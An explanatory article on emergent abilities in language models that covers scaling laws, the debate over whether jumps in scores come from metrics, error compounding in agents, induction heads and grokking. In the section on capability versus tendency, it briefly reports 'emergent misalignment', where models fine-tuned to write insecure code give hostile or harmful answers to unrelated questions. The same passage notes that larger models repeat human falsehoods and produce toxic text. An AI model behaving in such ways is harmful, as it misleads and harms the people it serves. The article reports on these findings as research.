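# Emergent and unpredictable capabilities in AI systems and what they imply for decision-makers

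## What "emergent" means and what counts as a surprise

An emergent ability is a skill that a large AI system has, that smaller systems of the same design lack, and that no one programmed in. The term came into wide use in 2022, when a group of researchers collected dozens of examples from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Large models could add three-digit numbers or answer exam questions, while smaller ones did no better than guessing. Scientists have argued ever since over whether such abilities appear suddenly and whether anyone could predict them. The argument matters to companies, regulators and armed forces because they have to make decisions about systems whose makers find out what the systems can do only after building them.

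### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers. A computer initially sets these at random, so the first outputs are gibberish. Training then repeats one step a vast number of times. The computer takes a passage of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts each parameter to make that token more probable.

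Developers track a model's progress by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, and the loss is the average of these values. The value is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred, so a lower loss means better predictions.

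The training procedure does not specify abilities such as addition or translation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". Developers choose the network's structure, the data and the training method, then test the model to see what it can do. They test with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so an ability that no test covers can go unnoticed. BIG-Bench, to which many researchers contributed, has more than 200 tasks, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from mathematics to law.

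Training compute measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes. A good rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

As compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where C is the compute and researchers fit the constants a and b to models they have already trained. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. This formula, called a scaling law, lets a developer estimate the loss of an expensive model from a series of cheap ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that these curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average over every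 kind of text, and arithmetic is only a small part of that text. Scores on a single task need not follow the curve, and some stay flat over a wide range of compute before rising sharply.

### The older sense

Philosophers and scientists used the word "emergence" long before anyone applied it to those scores. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875, and it roughly means a novel property that a system has once it reaches a certain complexity and that is distinct from the properties of its parts.

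When AI researchers discuss emergence, they usually cite *More Is Different*, by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that one can work out the world from those laws. "At each level of complexity entirely new properties appear," he wrote. One of his examples is a series of molecules that starts with ammonia, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, the idea of inversion no longer makes sense. No single step in the series is a break, but by the end chemists need a different description. Anderson did allow sharp transitions for very large bodies. In his other example, which is more relevant to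 forecasting, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it.

The philosopher Mark Bedau later defined the idea precisely in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions "but only by simulation". His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by one simple rule about their eight neighbours. One pattern of five live cells grows wildly, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

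Every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, as CSET says, because nobody can identify it by looking at the individual parameters. Havlík (2025) defends the same view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He cites an experiment in which changing a single parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training had the same effect as redrawing all the starting values at random, and he concludes that predicting when a network will acquire a given ability is practically impossible.

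That conclusion does not follow. Bedau points out that weakly emergent states are predictable in principle, and that even without a derivation people can find laws about them by watching many runs. For example, someone who tries enough random starting grids can say how often a "glider", a small travelling pattern, will soon appear. Scaling laws for loss are regularities of this sort. Researchers found them by training many models and measuring the loss, not by deriving them from the behaviour of single neurons. Two networks with different random starting points can also end up with nearly the same loss. So language models are emergent in the older sense, but we can't tell from this whether a particular ability will surprise anyone.

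### The sense of 2022

Wei and colleagues used the word more narrowly, calling an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Their graphs show that they mean abrupt improvement, although the definition taken literally would also include slow improvement. When score is plotted against training compute, the line stays near chance through several sizes of model and then climbs well above it.

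Arithmetic is the best-known case. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the model a few worked examples and then 2,000 random problems of each type. The full model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, while the next size down, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10% right. Memorization does not explain the result. When the team searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, they found only 17, and the model's mistakes included forgetting to carry a one.

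Scores on MMLU follow the same pattern. Its questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models, scored about that. The largest versions, with 280 billion parameters for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, did far better.

Such curves prove less than they seem to, because the points lie far apart. According to the compute figures Wei and colleagues list, the full GPT-3 used 14 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, with no model in between. The gap is 43-fold for Gopher and 66-fold for Chinchilla. The score rose somewhere in each gap, but the graph cannot show how steeply. The models in Google's LaMDA series are closer together, and their arithmetic scores still jumped at around 10²³ FLOPs, about five times the compute of the next smaller model.

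Deciding where an ability starts is also partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues say three-digit arithmetic starts with the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, although that model got more than 90% of the additions wrong and the big jump in accuracy came at the next model size. Two of them sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand, because "near-random" has no exact cutoff. They put "modified arithmetic" on the emergent list and "simple arithmetic" on the list of tasks that improve smoothly.

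These thresholds no longer show how large a model must be to perform a given task. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with no special training in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues expected smaller models to gain such abilities. They had already found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both bigger and trained with more compute, did not, and they suggested better data and design as possible reasons. Developers have since relied even less on size alone. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, attributes a growing share of improvement to post-training, the further training a model gets after learning to predict text.

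The definition from Wei and colleagues is still in use, although their examples are now in dispute. *Emergence* (2025), a review across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of their work, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their wording but warns that critics attribute the suddenness to the choice of metric. That criticism raises a question that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) pose in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*: is an ability still emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises steadily under a finer one?

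### An objection from complexity science

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence, in their field, means that a system has reorganised itself so that a new and shorter description of it works. Their model case is fluid dynamics, where an engineer who knows the pressure and total mass of a fluid can ignore the position of each molecule. There is "no requirement for discontinuity", and a discontinuity does not prove that emergence has occurred. A computer program that lacks its last control loop fails every test and passes once a programmer adds the loop, but no one would call that improvement emergent.

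On this view, a jump in a benchmark score is at most a reason to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of a compact internal model that the network uses. They discuss one candidate, a small network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal picture of the board. They do not firmly call this emergence, because another team described the supposed picture as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied on it was weak.

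They are right about the history of the word, but their standard is stricter than the one CSET and Havlík take from the same tradition, and it would exclude most of what those two call emergent. The label matters little to a decision-maker, since the score rose from 8% to 80% either way. The demand for internal evidence matters more, because it bears on whether an ability will carry over to unfamiliar cases. There is some reason to expect this if a network has formed a compact method for the task, but a network that has accumulated special cases may fail on the first unusual input. A benchmark score alone does not show which kind of network it is.

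### Sudden, unpredicted, unpredictable

Everyday talk of emergent abilities runs together three questions: was the change sudden, did anyone predict it, and could anyone have predicted it?

Suddenness is a property of a performance curve, and it depends on the scoring rule and on how closely spaced the models are. Whether anyone predicted the change is a matter of record. Strictly speaking, a surprise is an outcome outside the range allowed by a forecast that somebody stated beforehand. If nobody stated one, people may be startled, but no forecast has failed. Whether anyone could have predicted the change depends on the evidence and methods available at the time, and this is the hardest question to answer. One failed forecast does not show that a better one was impossible, and finding a formula that fits the results afterwards does not show that anyone would have found it in time.

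Wei and colleagues write that emergent abilities cannot be predicted "simply by extrapolating" the performance of smaller models. This is nearly true by definition, because an ability is called emergent when smaller models' scores on it stay flat, and extending a flat line predicts no improvement. A different measurement of the same small models might show a trend that can be extrapolated.

Whether a jump was sudden, whether researchers expected it, and whether they could have predicted it are separate questions, as three-digit addition shows. The jump was sudden, at least between neighbouring GPT-3 models, and CSET lists it among those that researchers did not expect. But it was perhaps predictable. Researchers who later counted correct digits instead of whole answers found a smooth rise from which they could work out the jump, though by then they knew it was there.

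The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing earns 50%. GPT-3 did no better than that when given one example. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed a different architecture of similar size. Google later scaled PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters without those changes, and the larger model scored clearly above chance. The improvement was sudden, and the best-placed experts had proposed a different solution, although they had offered only possible explanations and no numerical forecast. A yes-or-no answer can't be scored digit by digit to show partial progress, and Wei and colleagues, who examined several emergent tasks of other kinds, found no reliable way to predict at what scale performance would rise.

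### What a system can do and what it tends to do

All these examples concern capability, meaning what a system can do when people set it up and prompt it well. Test results depend on the setup. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with its reasoning setting at maximum and 14.2% with it at minimum. A tester who tried only the minimum setting would have reported that the model could not multiply.

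A tendency is what a system does without being asked, and it can change independently of capability. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions on which people often hold false beliefs, gives an early example. Wei and colleagues note that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods, although the largest was the first of them to beat guessing on MMLU. They also note that larger models could produce more toxic language, but that a prompt with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour reduced it. The prompt changed what the models were inclined to write, presumably without changing what they were able to write.

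Testers look for a capability by trying to get the best performance the system can give, but to find a tendency they have to watch what the system does across many ordinary situations. The phrase "emergent misalignment", which dates from 2025, refers to an unexpected tendency. Researchers fine-tuned models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions.

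## How gradual improvement shows up as a sudden jump in scores

Most of the jumps researchers had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such a rule can produce a jump even when the models improve smoothly.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

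Suppose a task takes L steps, such as writing the L digits of a sum, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, the chance of a flawless answer is p^L. For ten steps, a p of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.1%, a p of 0.9 gives 35%, and a p of 0.99 gives 90%. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct digits less than doubles, while the share of flawless answers grows more than 350-fold.

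Model size comes in through the loss, the negative logarithm of p. Turned round, p equals e^(−loss), and the score for the whole answer equals e^(−L × loss). Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, as scaling laws suggest. To see what follows, suppose that every tenfold increase in size halves the loss on each step, starting from a model that gets half its steps right:

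| Size, relative to the smallest model | Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps in ten | Flawless ten-step answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.8 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.4 | 65% |

The number of wrong steps is close to the paper's token edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. The number of wrong steps falls steadily from the first row, while the score in the last column stays near zero and then climbs. That climb takes several tenfold increases in model size, so it looks like a leap mainly to someone who has trained few models. A developer with only the smallest model and the one 1,000 times larger would see the score go from 0.1% to 42%.

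Under this formula, a longer answer delays the rise in scores without making it steeper. L only multiplies the loss, so on a logarithmic scale of model size, a ten-step task has the same curve as a one-step task, shifted towards larger models. With the numbers in the table, a model needs about 2,000 times as many parameters to get the same score on ten steps as on one. The ability seems to appear where this shifted curve rises noticeably above zero.

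The same arithmetic limits how much a scoring rule can hide when answers are short. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition jumped from under 10% to 80.2% with a 13-fold increase in parameters. If the answer has three digits (some sums have four), the chance of getting each digit right must have risen from under 46% to about 93%, so a score with partial credit would also show a steep climb.

### Tests too small to register a success

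A score of 0.1% is also hard to tell from zero. If a model's true success rate is 0.1% and the test has 200 questions, the chance that it gets all of them wrong is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If a later model's success rate is five times as high, the chance is still 37%. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the weaker model succeed at least once. On a smaller test, the ability may grow while the published score stays at zero.

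Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoid this problem by having the model answer the same question up to 100,000 times, until an answer passes, and dividing passes by attempts to get a success rate. Their smaller models passed about once in 100,000 attempts, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and the rate rose steadily with model size. They used these rates to forecast the score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters on a programming test before training it, and came within 0.05% of the result. The method does not work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide such small differences.

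### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They first had the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped at the largest model. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They then generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, got more answers fully right than expected by chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L implies. These results fit the theory well, but the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so an abrupt change in the trend between those two sizes would not be visible.

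Their second test surveyed BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred scoring rules. To search for jumps, they used an "emergence score", which divides the whole range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model to the next. At most 5 of the 39 rules showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, they found emergence under 4 rules, and two of those accounted for more than 92% of the cases. These two were exact string match, which requires the output to equal the target character for character, and multiple choice grade, which awards a point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

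The automatic search may have missed real jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The 92% figure does not depend on that threshold, but it is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules, because rules that score most of the tasks will also account for most of the jumps.

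The p^L explanation doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single choice. On a question with four options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 24% to 26% can go from no credit to full credit. The average score jumps only if many questions make this switch at about the same model size. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps under this all-or-nothing scoring, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

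For the third test, the researchers set out to produce jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when they received credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

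The image experiments prove that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps reported in language models. The paper's limitations section states that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models "cannot display emergent abilities". Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

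### Agents that must get many steps right

The formula also applies to agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a given probability s. The answer is ln s / ln p, where p is the probability of getting each step right. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy on single steps therefore lets the agent manage tasks ten times as long, but would barely change its score on a benchmark of short questions.

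This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that steps are independent, and that any error makes the whole task fail. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that even the digits of a sum aren't independent. Agents' tasks depart further from these assumptions, in ways that can make the calculated success rate too low or too high.

An agent can make a mistake and still complete its task if it runs its program, reads the error message and corrects the code. Suppose it gets 90% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Only 1% of its steps then go wrong for good, so it completes 90% of ten-step tasks, compared with 35% if it made the same mistakes and repaired none. A modest gain in noticing errors can therefore produce a jump in task success that single-step accuracy does not predict. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation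 that tests AI agents, compared transcripts of failed runs by older and newer models and found that the newer ones were markedly better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The researchers then put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. This happened with larger models too, but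 not with models trained to reason before answering.

According to *LEAD* (2026), a single step that a model consistently gets wrong can make a long task fail, even if the system takes a majority vote over several attempts. Voting only removes errors that differ from one attempt to the next.

It is still unclear how these effects add up. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR measured them at between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ord has since withdrawn the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds, so agents do better on long tasks than a constant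 rate predicts.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve of success against task length as an agent that becomes more reliable during each task, so the curve alone cannot show which is happening. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on half its tasks and 90% on the other half, its average success is 63% at ten steps and about 30% at fifty. Compounding the ten-step average would predict only 10% at fifty steps, so the result could suggest that the agent becomes more reliable as it goes along, even though its failure rate on each task never changed. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy per step therefore depends on the length of the task, and compounding performance on short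 tasks is not enough to calculate performance on long ones.

### Whether a smoother score is the right one

The most common reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people usually need the whole answer. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of 15 + 23. An answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is no more useful to someone who wants the sum, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues likewise object that they can learn little from a smoother substitute metric about the exact-match score they care about.

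This is a good reason to keep reporting exact scores, and someone deciding whether to rely on a system should look at them. It doesn't rebut the argument about p^L, which is about what causes the jump. If p is rising steadily and an analyst knows L, the exact score is predictable however steeply it rises.

Wei's stronger objection is that the researchers chose the smooth scores after the jumps had happened, and he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use such scores to predict exact-match or multiple-choice results. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the metric explanation in their 2022 paper, where they wrote that exact match can disguise gradual gains. They measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was already improving among models that scored no better than chance, but this did not help them forecast the jumps. They called the explanation "at best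 an incomplete" one, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no series of steps over which errors could compound. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objects that the abilities are still unpredictable as long as nobody can say which scores will rise abruptly, or when.

The forecast by Hu and colleagues partly answers this, since they made it before training the model. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a more mixed result. It tested 19 models on problems that require a chain of steps and, for each step, fitted a straight line to the results of all but the best five. The lines predicted how the best five would do on every step except the last. In one set of problems the last step was a simple division, so the failure there probably came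 from errors that had built up in earlier steps. Someone who had only these lines would still have got the final score wrong.

Predictions of this kind also require the forecaster to know what the steps are. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can measure height, but for many real tasks, nobody may know how to break the task into simpler parts with predictable scores until some system has solved it. An analyst can break down addition this way, but might well be unable to do the same for finding a new kind of software flaw.

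### Thresholds that remain under a finer score

Some abrupt changes remain under a different metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Wei points to a large kink in the loss itself on transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists this task with modular arithmetic, questions on the periodic table and French–English translation as tasks where the discontinuity persists.

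In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against training loss, models of every size fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct token, and then began to climb.

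When Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that this means little. On four-option questions, a model that always puts its whole probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability, and the models began to score below 0.75 at the same threshold as before. Du and colleagues think the same problem affects the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of options, as the values suggest, then only the largest LaMDA beat random guessing on the four tasks they plotted.

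This is strong evidence that not every flat stretch comes from a crude metric, but weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because scores climbed gradually once past the threshold. The researchers also didn't rescore the word problems, so compounding errors may explain the flat stretch there. The value of 2.2 holds only for their data and their way of splitting text into tokens, so another developer can't use it as a warning threshold.

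Two other findings suggest that the metric is not the only cause of sudden jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the processing stages that text passes through in turn. The task shows that real thresholds are possible, but not how many of the published jumps they explain.

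If compounding (p^L) fully explained the scores, plotting ln(−ln score) against the logarithm of model size would give a straight line, and a longer task would only move the line up. On several more ordinary tasks, Hu and colleagues found that the line bends because improvement speeds up as models grow. Steps that improve at different rates would bend the line the other way, so compounding cannot explain these results. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models contain several internal circuits that can each produce the answer.

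### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat average can also hide gains on some questions and losses on others. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option. As models got larger, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. On the easiest questions, it rose, fell, and then rose for good. These trends roughly offset each other among the smaller models, so the average hardly changed. The average began to rise sharply at about the model size where performance on the easy questions started improving again, because both groups were then improving together.

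One of the hard questions suggests why a larger model might do worse. The question is which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", a probability of only 18%, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which larger networks first fit the noise in their training data and then overcome this problem as they grow further.

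Wu and Lo found such opposing trends on six multiple-choice datasets, and they doubt that every emergent ability follows the pattern. Their continuous score did not remove every jump: scores on Persian question-answering rose smoothly, but those on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

Wu and Lo also used the pattern to make forecasts. They fitted separate curves to the easy and the hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then averaged the curves and converted the result into accuracy. This captured the rise on MMLU, which the standard method of fitting one S-shaped curve to the overall score missed. But Wu and Lo already had results from models on both sides of the threshold. They located the threshold by eye and chose the form of each curve to suit the shapes they had already seen. They also sorted the questions by how well the smaller models had done on them, which builds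 in some of the contrast between the groups. A developer whose largest model is still below the threshold would not know where it was, and would have to judge whether a jump was coming from a dip on some questions and a rise on others.

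## Abrupt changes inside a model during training

Most of the studies so far compared finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also follow a single model through training, because developers save copies, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. They can test each checkpoint and inspect the network inside it. If a new mechanism forms in the network just as its predictions suddenly improve, the jump isn't only a product of the scoring rule.

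### Induction heads

A language model predicts an unusual name better the second time it appears in a text, although the model's parameters have not changed. Researchers call this use of earlier text "in-context learning", and in small models they have traced most of it to a simple mechanism that forms early in training.

Modern language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. The layers contain attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

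The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later repeats "Mrs". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head uses that record to find "Dursley" and makes it a more likely next word. This works for any two tokens, even random ones.

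Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. At first the difference was below 0.15, so 450 extra tokens of context raised the typical probability of the correct token by at most 16%. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, a gain of roughly 50%. It then stayed there for the rest of training, in models of many sizes.

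The change appears in the overall loss only as a small bump, where the loss briefly falls faster. To measure the change inside the models, the researchers gave them repeated random sequences of tokens and scored each head by how strongly it picked out the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Heads with high scores appeared abruptly in the same window. One-layer models, which can't combine heads from two layers, formed no induction heads, had no bump in their loss and gained little in-context learning.

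The two changes might still have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers in general. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small trained models eliminated much of their in-context learning, and nearly all of it in models built only from attention heads. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, for which they had only 15 checkpoints, so the evidence for those models is correlational.

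The new mechanism made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A copying mechanism should have both effects, so this is further evidence that the models had changed in a specific way.

When an abrupt change happens depends on the training set-up, and the timing can follow a regular pattern. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after fewer tokens when the model trains on shorter passages or smaller batches (the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model). In a simplified version of the task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found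 that the training time before induction heads form grows with the square of the passage length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network gets all its training examples right and only much later learns to solve examples it has not seen. Power, Burda and colleagues found this in a transformer with about 400,000 parameters (*Grokking*, 2022). They trained it on division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. They used half of all possible problems for training and the rest for testing. The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems within 1,000 steps. It made almost no progress on the test problems before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy on them.

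The loss on the test problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, and only then began to fall for good. Someone watching it would probably have stopped the run long before the network learned to divide.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside one such network, which learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The trained network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A total of more than a full turn wraps round, just as the sum wraps round at 113. The network does this at five frequencies, as if on five circles turning at different speeds, and gives the answer that fits all five. Performance fell to chance when the researchers erased these frequencies, and improved slightly when they erased all the others.

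Once they knew the method, they could measure how much the network relied on it at each checkpoint. They erased the five frequencies and looked at the loss on the training examples. As long as the network was answering from memory, the erasure did no harm. The harm grew steadily from about the 1,400th pass through the training data:

| Passes through the training data | Loss on training examples | Loss on unseen examples | Inside the network |
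|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | The network memorises answers and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | The circuit for adding angles forms gradually |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers fade away |

The last stage comes from weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters towards zero. Memorised answers need larger parameters than the circuit does, so weight decay favours the circuit and gradually removes the memorised answers. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or a similar rule. Weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking, though, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run.

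With induction heads, the network and its predictions change in the same narrow window, whereas in grokking the network changes gradually for thousands of passes before its performance on unseen examples improves. The late drop appears in the loss on those examples, which gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain it. A better measurement would have revealed the progress earlier, but Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track only because they had studied the finished network. They also could not have predicted when the drop would come.

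Grokking can occur outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it in arithmetic. It depends partly on the amount of data. The gap between training and test performance closes when a network has plenty of examples.

### Skills learned one at a time

A theory of these changes also has to explain why the average loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn in units called quanta. Each is a fact or skill that a network either has or lacks, and training adds the most frequently useful ones first.

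Suppose the k-th unit helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a constant. After a network has learned n units, the loss it could still remove comes from the units it lacks and is proportional to n^−α. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so this removable loss follows a scaling law. For Pythia, a family of open language models, the measured α is about 0.083. According to the theory, a model ten times as large then has ten times as many units, but its removable loss is only 17% lower. When a model already has many units, learning one more barely changes its average loss.

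The researchers built an artificial task that works this way. It has 500 subtasks, some common and some rare, and in each one the network must say whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones is odd or even. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

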